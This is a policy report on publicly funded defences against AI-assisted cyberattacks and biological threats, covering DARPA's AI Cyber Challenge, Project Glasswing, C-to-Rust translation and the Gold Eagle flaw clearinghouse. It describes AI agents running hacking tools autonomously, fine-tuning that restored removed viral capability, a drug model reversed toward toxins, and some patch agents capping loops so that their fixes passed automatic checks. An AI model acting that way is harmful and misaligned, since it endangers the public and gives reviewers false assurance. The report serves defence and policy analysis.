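# Government-funded defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats, and their overlap with CBRN defence

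## What these defences are for and why governments pay for them

AI-enabled misuse is deliberate harm by people who use AI to plan or carry out an attack. Governments worry most about cyberattacks and biological attacks. People use AI to break into computer systems every day. AI-assisted biological attacks are so far only a risk, and the evidence about them comes from tests and from companies' reports of suspicious users.

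A government can restrict the AI by requiring developers to test their models, make them refuse dangerous requests, or limit who may use them. It can also harden the targets by paying for defences that make an attack fail or do less damage, whichever AI the attacker used. These defences include software repairs, backups, disease surveillance, respirators and vaccines.

Official budgets usually group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear hazards. This grouping, known as CBRN, has military roots. CBRN defence means detecting these hazards, protecting people from them, decontaminating, and treating those exposed. Biodefence covers measures against harmful biological agents, especially those released on purpose, though much of it works just as well against natural outbreaks.

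### Restricting the model or hardening the target

Restriction is attractive because it acts at the source and costs little public money. Developers already do some of it. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written for a group of governments, records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices who wanted biological weapons.

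Such safeguards hold only while the developer controls the model. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July paper from a panel at the Atlantic Council think tank, points out that anyone can download an open model, modify it and run it without company oversight. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, cites an assessment of 57 leading AI tools for biology, in which 61.5% of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The review also describes Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans out of the training data, but other researchers then trained it further on 110 such viruses and recovered a modest part of the missing ability.

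Cyber tools show the same pattern. A US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), described an open-source attack tool whose developer withdrew it in October 2026, after its misuse became public. Copies, local variants and a commercial version kept circulating.

So restriction gives defenders time, and how much depends on the field. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, expects limits on the leading chatbots to do less against biological threats than against cyberattacks, because chatbots are not the main tools for designing biological molecules. Hardening, by contrast, costs money in advance and protects only the targets somebody has paid to protect. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work and governments that wait may leave people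 exposed. Hardening has an advantage here because a repaired hospital network or a stock of respirators is still useful if the forecasts about AI turn out wrong.

### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

For most of 2026, officials expected a surge of AI-assisted attacks but did not see one. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen to match. On 3 November, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber-defence agency, warned of an unprecedented rise in cyberattacks in the coming months. Experts had still not observed more exploitation of software flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

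Three weeks later, the NCSC gave a different account. Its 24 November post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using agentic frameworks, programs in which an AI model runs hacking tools on its own, reads the results and tries again. According to Martin's (2026) *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency said these programs were fast, searched exhaustively and cost little to run. It also found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

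That finding affects where public money should go. Since attackers mostly get in through known gaps, much of the work is routine maintenance in organisations that underinvest in security. Research would be the obvious thing to fund if attackers were relying on flaws that nobody knew about.

The best published count comes from Japan, where companies must report leaks of personal data to a regulator within days. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) puts reports of unauthorised access at fewer than 200 a month from April to June and 830 in the first 16 days of October. There were 303 in September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), so the daily rate rose about fivefold from September to October. The count leaves out banks and telecoms firms, and including them would raise the total. But one attack on a cloud provider can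 produce reports from many of its customers, so there may have been fewer attacks than reports. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the regulator's figures do not separate those that did.

American evidence includes fewer figures but supports the same conclusion. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), an announcement of 5 December, dates the campaigns from at least October. It lists government and law enforcement among the targets, along with other critical infrastructure, meaning services such as water, power and hospitals whose failure endangers the public. ("Super intelligence" is the term that an executive order tells agencies to use for AI.) Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, noted that the FBI named no victims and announced no arrests, and that the Cybersecurity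 and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber-defence agency, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI's November alert was more specific, reporting that people with minimal technical skill could now run complex operations against many targets at once, and that some intruders had gone from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours.

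Physical equipment is at risk too. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reported in August that US agencies had warned of hackers using AI-written scripts against the industrial controllers that run pumps and other machinery in energy, water and farming.

Attackers may not go on using only old weaknesses. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, it was prompted by two AI models solving the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The designers had not planted any flaw in the test for the models to find.

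### What AI adds for a would-be biological attacker

Researchers want to measure "uplift", meaning how much an AI system increases a person's ability to cause biological harm. The usual comparison is with someone who has internet access but not the AI system.

Early trials found little evidence that AI helped participants. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild gain, which was not statistically significant. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference in viability between attack plans that teams wrote with and without AI. Both trials used models that are now several generations old.

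In the most direct laboratory test since then, 153 people attempted tasks resembling part of the process of building a virus, with access to mid-2025 AI models assigned at random. Those with access were not significantly more likely to complete the tasks, though they got somewhat further through the intermediate steps. By contrast, in a 2026 study of eight sets of computer tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On a written test of laboratory troubleshooting, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

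AI helps a great deal with desk work but, on this evidence, not much with laboratory work. The main dispute is over how far to trust the laboratory finding. The models in that trial are more than a year old, and a trial of 153 people can miss a moderate effect. Chan and colleagues also cite a later analysis, according to which researchers overrate the barrier of tacit knowledge, the skill gained through practice that written protocols leave out. It also concludes that current models can guide a user accurately through recovering a live virus from commercially made DNA. Even if that is right, a novice would still have to carry out the steps correctly.

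The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense is more pessimistic. It states that people with modest scientific backgrounds produce significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they have a leading AI model. It does not cite the trials behind that statement, and a stronger plan does not show that someone could carry it out.

Some AI experts who have worked on synthetic virus design dismiss the danger. Kaelber, a virus researcher, names Claus Wilke and David Bellamy as examples. He says sceptics believe that designing viruses is too hard for AI to add anything to the best human work, and that production demands so much expertise that even states could not manage it. Kaelber thinks this view is complacent, but he is equally unconvinced that an AI will invent a virus that ends civilisation. He thinks AI tools already let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but cannot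 invent new ones from nothing, and that nobody can manufacture a virus without vital parts of the biological supply chain.

Even so, the situation is changing because protein design has become much more reliable. By his figures, about one in a thousand proteins designed to bind to a chosen target worked in 2022, and about half did in 2025. A small team can now attempt work that used to need a large one.

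Chan and colleagues found no published study that goes from an AI design to a working new human pathogen. Researchers have used AI to write the genomes of 16 viable viruses that infect bacteria, which is real progress but still far from a weapon. An attacker would also have to produce the agent in quantity and release it. To cause large-scale harm, the agent would need to survive in the environment, spread between people and evade their immunity.

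These obstacles affect some attackers more than others. A lone actor can get information from AI but then gets stuck on the laboratory work. An organised group can pool the skills and equipment needed to put the information into practice, and an insider can bypass the checks. States gain the least in relative terms because they start with the most capability, but Chan and colleagues warn that a modest improvement could matter more in a well-equipped programme than a large one in a makeshift laboratory.

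### Four jobs and the arithmetic of layers

A defence can do one of four jobs. Each has a cyber version and a biological one.

| Job | Against a cyberattack | Against a biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Find and repair flaws in software before attackers use them | Check orders for made-to-order DNA, and the customers who place them, before shipping |
| Detect | Watch networks for unusual traffic and logins | Read the genetic material in samples from patients or sewage |
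| Block | Isolate affected machines and cancel stolen credentials | Put respirators, filters or germicidal light between the pathogen and the lungs |
| Treat or recover | Restore data from backups and rebuild systems | Give vaccines and drugs, and decontaminate |

Detection differs from the other defences in the list because it stops nothing by itself. Its value depends on how much sooner it lets the others start, and on whether anyone has funded them.

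A simple formula helps in comparing the four:

expected harm = attempts × chance that each succeeds × damage per success

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on a group of hospitals, 1% succeed, and each success costs £200,000. The expected harm is £2 million a year. If AI lets the same criminals make five times as many attempts, the expected harm rises to £10 million a year, even though their success rate is still 1%. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes roughly this change, with AI unlikely to alter what attackers want but highly likely to raise the speed, scale and efficiency of their work.

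For biology, the same formula multiplies small numbers by a very large one. One serious attempt every twenty years, with a one-in-fifty chance of success and a million deaths if it succeeds, averages 1,000 deaths a year. These inputs are invented because nobody knows the real ones, and a plausible range would probably span a factor of a hundred. The average also doesn't describe a typical year, since almost every year would have no deaths. Even so, halving any one factor halves the expected harm, whatever the other two are. A drug that saves half the victims therefore reduces expected deaths by the same proportion as a screening system that stops half the attempts.

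The effects of defences in series also multiply. If three independent layers each stop half of the attempts that reach them, one in eight attempts (½ × ½ × ½) gets through all three. This is the case for defence in depth, and it explains why a programme with mediocre test results may still be worth funding.

The benefit of combining layers depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose three otherwise independent layers each stop half of all attempts when tested alone, but one attempt in five uses a trick that defeats all three. Each layer must then stop 62.5% of the attempts that don't use the trick. About 24% of all attempts now get through, nearly twice the 12.5% that would get through if the layers were fully independent. Adding more layers with the same weakness can never bring the figure below 20%. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem.

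Defences often share weaknesses like this. An intruder who destroys the original data can also destroy backups kept on the same network. DNA suppliers have relied heavily on comparing orders with known dangerous sequences, and *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (Feldman and Feldman, 2025) describes filters on AI design tools that make the same kind of comparison. A sequence unfamiliar enough to pass one check may well pass the other. A respirator doesn't share this weakness, because it traps particles without having to recognise their sequence.

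### Why private buyers spend too little

Much of the benefit of a defence goes to people who did not pay for it. For example, a breach might cost a company £1 million and its customers £4 million. Suppose a security upgrade costing £150,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of a breach by ten percentage points. The company would save an average of £100,000 a year, less than the upgrade costs, so it would decline. But the company and its customers together would save £500,000 a year. The Japanese breaches that spread from cloud providers to their customers followed this pattern. The NCSC's November statement *Cyber chief* attributes British organisations' exposure to "tech on the cheap".

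Biological defence is a clearer case of this problem. A person who avoids infection also avoids infecting others, and early warning of an outbreak helps everybody, including those who did not help fund it. Economists call such benefits public goods, and markets supply too few of them because each beneficiary can wait for somebody else to pay. Drug development has a related problem. Feldman and Feldman observe that private investment in AI-designed medicines goes to common diseases with strong commercial prospects, which leaves little work on the rare, fast-changing or engineered pathogens that matter most for biodefence. Governments are almost the only customers for a treatment for a disease that nobody has yet.

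This argument shows that private buyers will underspend, but not that any particular public programme works or that public payment is the right remedy. A government could instead make the careless company liable for its customers' losses or require the upgrade by law. Public payment makes most sense where the organisation at risk cannot afford to comply, as with a small water utility, or where there is nobody to regulate, as with watching for outbreaks.

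### Is defence too slow, and can it backfire?

Critics of these programmes argue that attackers will always move faster. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, said in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and he expects AI to favour attackers at least in the short term. Defenders have more to lose when their AI makes a mistake. A hospital's defensive AI may shut down the hospital's own wards, whereas an attacker loses only a few minutes.

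Feldman and Feldman find a similar gap in biology, where software can propose new proteins far faster than laboratories can test them. They gave three leading prediction tools 13 well-known pairs of viral proteins and the human receptors they attach to. The tools missed five, six and four of the pairs. None predicted that any of four mutated versions of the protein the COVID-19 virus uses to attach to human cells would bind, though experiments had confirmed that all four still do. The test was small, but many of these pairs had been in the tools' training data, so such tools seem unlikely to detect something new.

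AI speeds up repair as well as attack. Martin reported that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a very widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use) in a single month this autumn. A patch, the change that removes a vulnerability, can protect every user of the program, but only once they install it, and that step still happens at human speed. The FBI advises organisations to automate the first steps of containment, such as isolating a machine, and to have staff review them afterwards. The AI attack programs are also easy to detect for now, though the NCSC warns that later versions may be stealthier.

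Feldman and Feldman conclude from their results that governments should stop relying on filters and build the capacity to design, test and manufacture treatments within days. But this approach also depends on speed, and no country can yet work that fast. To address the problem of slowness, governments would do better to buy defences that are ready before an attack and work without identifying the agent, which specialists call threat-agnostic defences. Kaelber argues for a related conclusion, that defence should rest mainly on the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses, because near-term AI risks resemble the older ones.

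The other common objection is that defensive research can itself create hazards, and this has happened. The programs behind the autumn's attacks began as tools for red teaming, in which security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses. In chemistry, Chan and colleagues recall that researchers took an AI model built for drug discovery, reversed its goal from avoiding toxicity to seeking it, and within hours had tens of thousands of candidate poisons.

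It is less clear how much harm such research adds. The NCSC judged that the tools inside the attack programs gave the typical attacker no capability that was previously out of reach, so the defenders' work mainly made attacks faster and cheaper. That still matters, given how a fivefold increase in attempts changes the formula's result. Feldman and Feldman would limit the most sensitive biological data to certified laboratories and trusted partners, and the Commission wants secure facilities for testing dangerous AI capabilities. Both measures reduce the hazard without removing it. The objection barely applies to air filters, respirators and backups, which teach an attacker almost nothing, so a government that takes it seriously has a reason to spend more of its money on them.

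### What two reviews of 2026 would buy

Two American reviews from the summer of 2026 set out what governments should fund. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense made AI the sixteenth technology priority in a programme that already had fifteen, and listed six investments:

- surveillance and forecasting across human, animal, plant and environmental data
- diagnostics, the discovery of treatments and vaccines, and planning for the response
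- forensic tools to trace where a pathogen came from
- watermarks and similar marks that identify AI-designed sequences
- secure facilities for testing AI models before release
- screening of DNA suppliers and other points where a digital design could become physical material

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, covers similar ground under prevention (which includes DNA screening), detection, attribution, readiness and response, and resilience. It gives more room to supply chains and international cooperation. Its title also implies that attackers have less reason to strike a society they expect to absorb the blow and recover. The formula above leaves this effect out because it treats the number of attempts as fixed. The effect is plausible for states, but less so for attackers who want only to kill. The Commission's paper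 does not estimate the cost of any of its six items.

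## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: paying for tools that find and repair software flaws

Hospitals, banks and power companies depend on open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of it, and few of its users pay for its security. In 2023 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, opened the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest to learn whether AI systems could find and repair flaws in such software without human help. DARPA ran the contest with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research.

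DARPA had run a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its own system, the earlier contest used simplified programs on an artificial computer design. The AI Cyber Challenge used real projects, including the network analyser Wireshark and the file-transfer tool curl.

### Prizes and rules

DARPA offered $29.5 million in prizes (DARPA, 2024). Forty-two teams entered, and the best seven at the August 2024 semi-final won $2 million each and had a year to improve their systems before the final. The top three finalists won further prizes of $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million (DARPA, 2025). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 worth of access to their models.

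A team had to agree to release its system under an open-source licence before it could collect a prize or enter the final. The government would pay for a system once, and any hospital or volunteer could then use it.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the final by contestants and organisers, explains that the scoring was meant to reflect how much of a developer's time each submission would save. A working patch earned three to six points, and proof that a flaw existed earned one or two. Late submissions earned as little as half the points of immediate ones. Wrong answers reduced a team's score only slightly. A team that was right half the time on a challenge lost 6% of its score for that challenge.

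### From source code to patch

Each entrant's system received a program and, in two-thirds of the scored challenges, a recent change to it. The system first read the code, using conventional analysis tools and language models to find places where a mistake looked likely, such as a line that copies data from a file without checking the data's length.

Next the system tried to make the program fail. The standard method is fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of varied inputs and keeping those that reach new parts of the code. Fuzzing works badly when inputs must follow a strict format. For example, a random change to a PDF usually produces a broken file that the program rejects at once. Six of the seven finalists therefore had a language model read the code and write short scripts that generate well-formed inputs. Five also had a model construct an input aimed at one suspected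 flaw.

The systems confirmed a flaw by making the program crash. They ran each program with sanitizers, extra checks that halt it as soon as it does something forbidden, such as reading past the end of a block of memory. An input that repeatedly triggers the crash is good evidence that the flaw is real and spares the maintainers a false alarm.

To write the patch, a language model analysed the crash report, searched the code for the cause and proposed a change. The system rebuilt the program, tried the crashing input again and, in all but one team's design, ran the project's own tests. If a check failed, the system returned the error to the model for another attempt. Two teams also fuzzed the repaired program briefly, in case a slightly different input still crashed it.

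DARPA (2023) asked for patches that maintainers would probably accept, which is a higher standard than passing these automatic checks. Zhang and colleagues tried two other tools on the final's flaws: Claude Code, a general coding agent, and a minimal patch-writing agent taken from the winning team's system. Experts read the patches that passed every automatic check and rejected 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the minimal agent's. Some agents stopped an endless loop by capping its repetitions, without correcting the condition that should have ended it. One patch stopped an image library from crashing but got the colours at the edges wrong. The two top-scoring finalists did better, with 16% and 21% of their patches wrong.

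Those results come from 2025 models, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. But a project with limited tests has no automatic way to detect them, so someone who knows the code still has to read the patch.

### What the finalists achieved

The scored round of the final lasted about 143 hours. The organisers planted 63 flaws, most of which they wrote for the competition so that the models could not have seen them in training. DARPA reported that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 (86%) and patched 43 (68%), taking 45 minutes per patch on average. At the semi-final, the competing systems found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

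The improvement is real, but the figures somewhat overstate it. In the semi-final, a system got credit for a patch only if that system had first proved the flaw existed. The organisers dropped that rule for the final and gave the finalists larger budgets and more freedom. The 86% figure also combines the results of all seven systems, so any one of them is likely to do less well on its own.

Many of the planted flaws were also fairly easy to find. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary fuzzing, under good laboratory conditions, could find 34 of the 63. The language models were useful for the other 29. The finalists found 22 of these, mostly in challenges that pointed to a recent change in the code.

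Team Atlanta won with nearly 80% more points than the runner-up, Trail of Bits, mainly because its system kept running. Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed two rival systems. This explanation is easier to believe because members of Team Atlanta helped write the study and could have credited their win to something more impressive.

DARPA's most quoted figure is a cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" was any successful submission, including a correct verdict on somebody else's bug report. In the final, the teams spent $359,000 on computing and models and patched 54 distinct flaws (43 planted and 11 real), which is about $6,600 per repaired flaw. This overstates what a single user would pay, since seven teams were paying to work on the same flaws, but it is a better guide to the cost of a repair than $152.

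The count of real, unplanted flaws has changed with checking. DARPA announced 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. Woeste's *Hack to the Future*, an account from the non-profit that handled the disclosures, reports that engineers reproduced 27 issues but that some were not security problems. For instance, the maintainers of one document library already warn users to expect errors of any kind when it opens a file.

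### Use after the contest

DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million for teams that used their tools on real infrastructure software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by the time this phase ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and the government had paid out $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw.

According to Woeste, one finalist, FuzzingBrain, has since found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and maintainers have patched 36 of those flaws. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, now hosts two of the tools.

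The teams that built the tools made all these finds, and Woeste gives no example of maintainers routinely running one themselves. Cost is a likely reason. In the final, each system ran on a cluster of rented machines with a budget of hundreds of dollars per challenge, whereas Zhang and colleagues think small projects need a tool that runs cheaply on one computer.

A count of repaired flaws does not show that there were fewer attacks. This autumn's AI-assisted attackers relied on known flaws, so discovering new ones would not have stopped them.

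### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release, so they could secure their own software first. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join the project.

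Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious, and reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, examined 1,752 of them. About 91% were genuine, though only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. By late May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

Schneier (2026), a well-known security writer, focused on that last number in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and objected that the company was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic replies, in effect, that publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, and that many of the reports were still within the customary 90 days for a fix. It concedes that the low number also reflects a shortage of people, and some maintainers asked it to slow down.

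*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the independent research group Epoch AI, found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI could not say how much of the gain in finding flaws came from the model. Reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations reached 3.6 times their 2025 level in May, but Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, which maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

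### What is left for public money

That $100 million is more than three times DARPA's total prize fund. In 2023 it was uncertain whether AI could do this work, and a public contest was a sensible way to find out. Large companies now pay for the search for flaws themselves, at least in the software they depend on.

They have less reason to pay for repairs to code that nobody in particular owns. *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (Kertai and Castro, 2026) proposes a one-time $500 million federal programme of matching credits for using leading models to detect and mitigate flaws in critical or widely used systems. If most of the money went to detection, it would add to a backlog of reports that maintainers already cannot clear. Paying people to check reports and review patches would do more good.

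*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, asks Congress to fund open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities. It cautions that the strongest results for AI defence still come from pilots and controlled settings. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse and the programmes for utilities and hospitals address the separate problems of coordinating patches and getting them installed in places with no security staff.

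Governments can also pay for evidence of how well these tools work. DARPA opened its records to outsiders, which allowed them to work out how often the finalists' patches were wrong. No comparable data exist for Glasswing.

### Replacing the language

Patching removes flaws one at a time, while developers keep adding new ones. A more fundamental fix is to rewrite old programs in a language that prevents the most common kinds of flaw.

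The main cause is C, a language from the 1970s that relies on the programmer to check where data goes in memory. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026), a talk by the manager of DARPA's rewriting programme, gives a small example. A login program reserves eight bytes for the password the user types. It keeps a flag nearby in memory, which stays at 0 until the password proves correct. The program copies in whatever the user types without checking its length. If someone types too many characters, the extra ones overwrite the flag, which is then no longer 0, and the program logs the intruder in.

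Even the correct password overflows the buffer, because it has eight characters and C adds a zero byte to mark the end of a text. That byte overwrites a flag that is already 0, so nothing changes and ordinary testing would miss the mistake.

In a memory-safe language such as Rust, a piece of text is stored with its length, and the program makes room for a longer input or stops. Such languages prevent overflows and related errors, such as using memory after the program has released it. Wallach attributes roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems, such as Windows and the Chrome browser, to memory errors in C and its descendant C++. Rust does not prevent bad design, though. When Google's Gemini model translated the login program into Rust, the overflow disappeared, but anyone could still read the password in the code.

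The obstacle has been cost, with Wallach citing an industry estimate of $1,000 a line, or $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines. The problem matters to the Pentagon because its long-lived systems depend disproportionately on languages like C (DARPA, 2024). DARPA's TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust) began work in June 2025 with six teams. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) describes one of the awards, $5 million to a team from four universities. The programme aims to produce code as good as a skilled Rust programmer would write (DARPA, *TRACTOR*). Older translation software falls well short because it mostly produces Rust marked "unsafe", which switches off the protections.

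In August, Intel's team published *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026), which describes a tool that gives a language model one function or data structure at a time to translate, forbids unsafe code and retries until the result compiles. Where tests exist, the tool also swaps each translated piece into the old program and checks that the program behaves as before. With the better of two models, 75 of 80 small test projects passed all their tests.

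The team then translated a program of 112,000 lines without using its tests, to see how much repair the result would need. Translating about 4,600 pieces at 55 cents each cost roughly $2,500, or just over two cents a line. The translated program compiled, but several commands crashed. A developer got it through the official benchmark script with eight hours of work and another $6.50 of model use.

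The figure of two cents a line covers only the model's first draft, so it is not comparable with $1,000 a line. A developer had to guide the repair, reading the model's reasoning closely, and the team still confirmed exactly matching results for only one command.

A forty-year-old military system may have few tests and nobody left who knows the code, and Wallach asks what "equivalent" means when the old code is the only specification. He thinks persuading a team to abandon working C code will take strong evidence, and producing that evidence is now a better reason to fund TRACTOR than translation. Arvinte and Cornelius have made progress on this by having Mythos Preview write tests for 68 C libraries at an average of about $13 each. These tests guided the translator as effectively as tests written by experts did.

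### Whether attackers gain as much

DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said the contest's tools would give defenders "a much-needed edge". But anyone can download them, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could adapt them to build attacks. The tools can find an input that crashes a program, but they don't turn it into a working break-in. That gap offered more protection in 2025 than it does now, because turning a known flaw into an attack is where Epoch AI found the largest advance.

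Whether these tools help defenders more than attackers depends mostly on how many flaws the defenders repair. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each run of a tool has a 50% chance of finding each one, independently of earlier runs. An attacker who runs it on the unrepaired program finds about 50. If the maintainers run it first and fix everything it finds, the attacker finds about 25. If they fix only 14% of what it finds, the attacker still finds about 46. Maintainers had patched that share in Glasswing's open-source scan by late May.

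The tools therefore give defenders a large advantage at a company that scans new code before release and can update its users automatically, but only a small one at a volunteer project with a backlog. Users who are slow to install updates may end up worse off, because a published patch shows attackers where to look. Keeping DARPA's tools secret would have made little difference, given that Epoch AI judged other models already very good at finding flaws. A code translator such as Intel's is far less useful to an attacker, since rewriting a copy of someone else's program does not change the original.

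## The Gold Eagle clearinghouse: coordinating the repair of flaws that AI finds

Anthropic's scan of open-source software has kept producing reports faster than maintainers can act on them. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities to 680 projects, and to its knowledge maintainers had patched 629. On 22 May the totals were 1,596 and 97, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100 a month.

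Some of the gap is harmless, because most of the reports went out without an outside check and include false alarms. But this is only one company's scan, and many other people are now running similar ones. In response, the US government opened a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle in July 2026 to collect reports of AI-found flaws, remove duplicates and get the most dangerous flaws repaired first.

### From discovery to an installed patch

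A vulnerability normally goes through six steps:

1. A person or an AI model finds a suspected flaw. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates by November.
2. Somebody reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report. Anthropic uses six outside security firms for this, and they had reviewed about one candidate in six.
3. The finder tells the maintainers privately and keeps the details secret, customarily for 90 days or until a patch is ready.
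4. The maintainers write and test a patch. For a serious flaw this takes two weeks on average.
5. They release the patch, often with a public notice and a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which gives each flaw a single name.
6. Users install it. Companies that have built the code into their own products must first update those products.

AI has sped up the discovery of flaws far more than the later steps. Anthropic says human review limits its pace, and it holds confirmed flaws that it has not had the capacity to report. Further delays occur with maintainers and then with users, who may not know that they have the faulty code. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* cites the 2021 flaw in Log4j, an open-source logging tool. CISA and private companies spent months finding the products that contained it, because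 few software makers document the open-source code they use.

Delay in installing a released patch is especially dangerous, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that attackers can use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. It also cited the security company Mandiant's finding that patches arrived, on average, seven days after the attacks they were meant to stop.

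AI also weakens the case for secrecy before release, because if one person can find a flaw with a model, someone else probably can too. In a May discussion on a mailing list published by Openwall (2026), one contributor suggested treating every flaw found with a language model as trivial for others to discover, and not trying to keep it private. Maintainers of the Linux kernel and of software that directs internet traffic appeared to agree. If they are right, the 90 days of secrecy protect users less than they used to, and a slow repair puts them at greater risk.

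### Why the order of repair matters

An example with invented figures shows how delays grow when discovery outpaces repair. Suppose that finders confirm 1,000 flaws a month and maintainers can repair 600. The backlog grows by 400 a month and reaches 4,800 after a year. If maintainers work in order of arrival, a flaw reported at that point waits eight months (4,800 ÷ 600). The wait for new reports exceeds the customary 90 days of secrecy after four and a half months.

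Suppose attackers would use only 600 of the year's 12,000 flaws, or 5%. Repairing flaws in order of arrival would leave 240 of these dangerous ones open at the end of the year. Hiring enough people to raise repairs by a tenth would reduce that to 204. Identifying every dangerous flaw and repairing those first would reduce it to almost zero without new staff, because all 600 could be repaired in a month. Even a ranking that missed a quarter of the dangerous flaws and wrongly marked 900 others as urgent would leave fewer than 70 dangerous ones open.

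The assumption that attackers use only a small share of flaws is realistic. The CVE Program (2026), which runs the catalogue, held a forum on AI-found flaws on 30 July, and more than 700 people registered. Jerry Gamblin argued in a talk titled "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled" that the catalogue's growth mostly reflects better reporting. Another speaker, Robert Hansen, said that the number of published flaws was growing much faster than the number attackers use. But some of the people who handle the reports described ten times as many as before, and many described backlogs and burnout. These accounts are compatible, because a backlog of 4,800 flaws may do little damage if it contains none of the dangerous ones.

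Chris Nims of the bank Capital One made a good argument at the forum against too much sorting. His engineers can spend longer debating whether attackers could exploit a flaw than they would need to fix it. AI now writes many of the fixes, and about 80% of those he discussed needed no changes after human review. In the example, tools like the patch writers from DARPA's contest would raise the figure of 600, and the backlog would disappear if that figure passed 1,000. But Capital One has paid engineers and releases new software continuously, while deciding what to fix first will matter for some time to a volunteer project or a factory that can stop its machines only twice a year.

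### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order that created the clearinghouse on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director (the White House's head of cyber policy), CISA and the Pentagon's National Security Agency (NSA). The clearinghouse was to find and confirm flaws, set priorities for repair, help distribute patches and coordinate scanning so that participants did not all search the same code. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could choose whether to take part.

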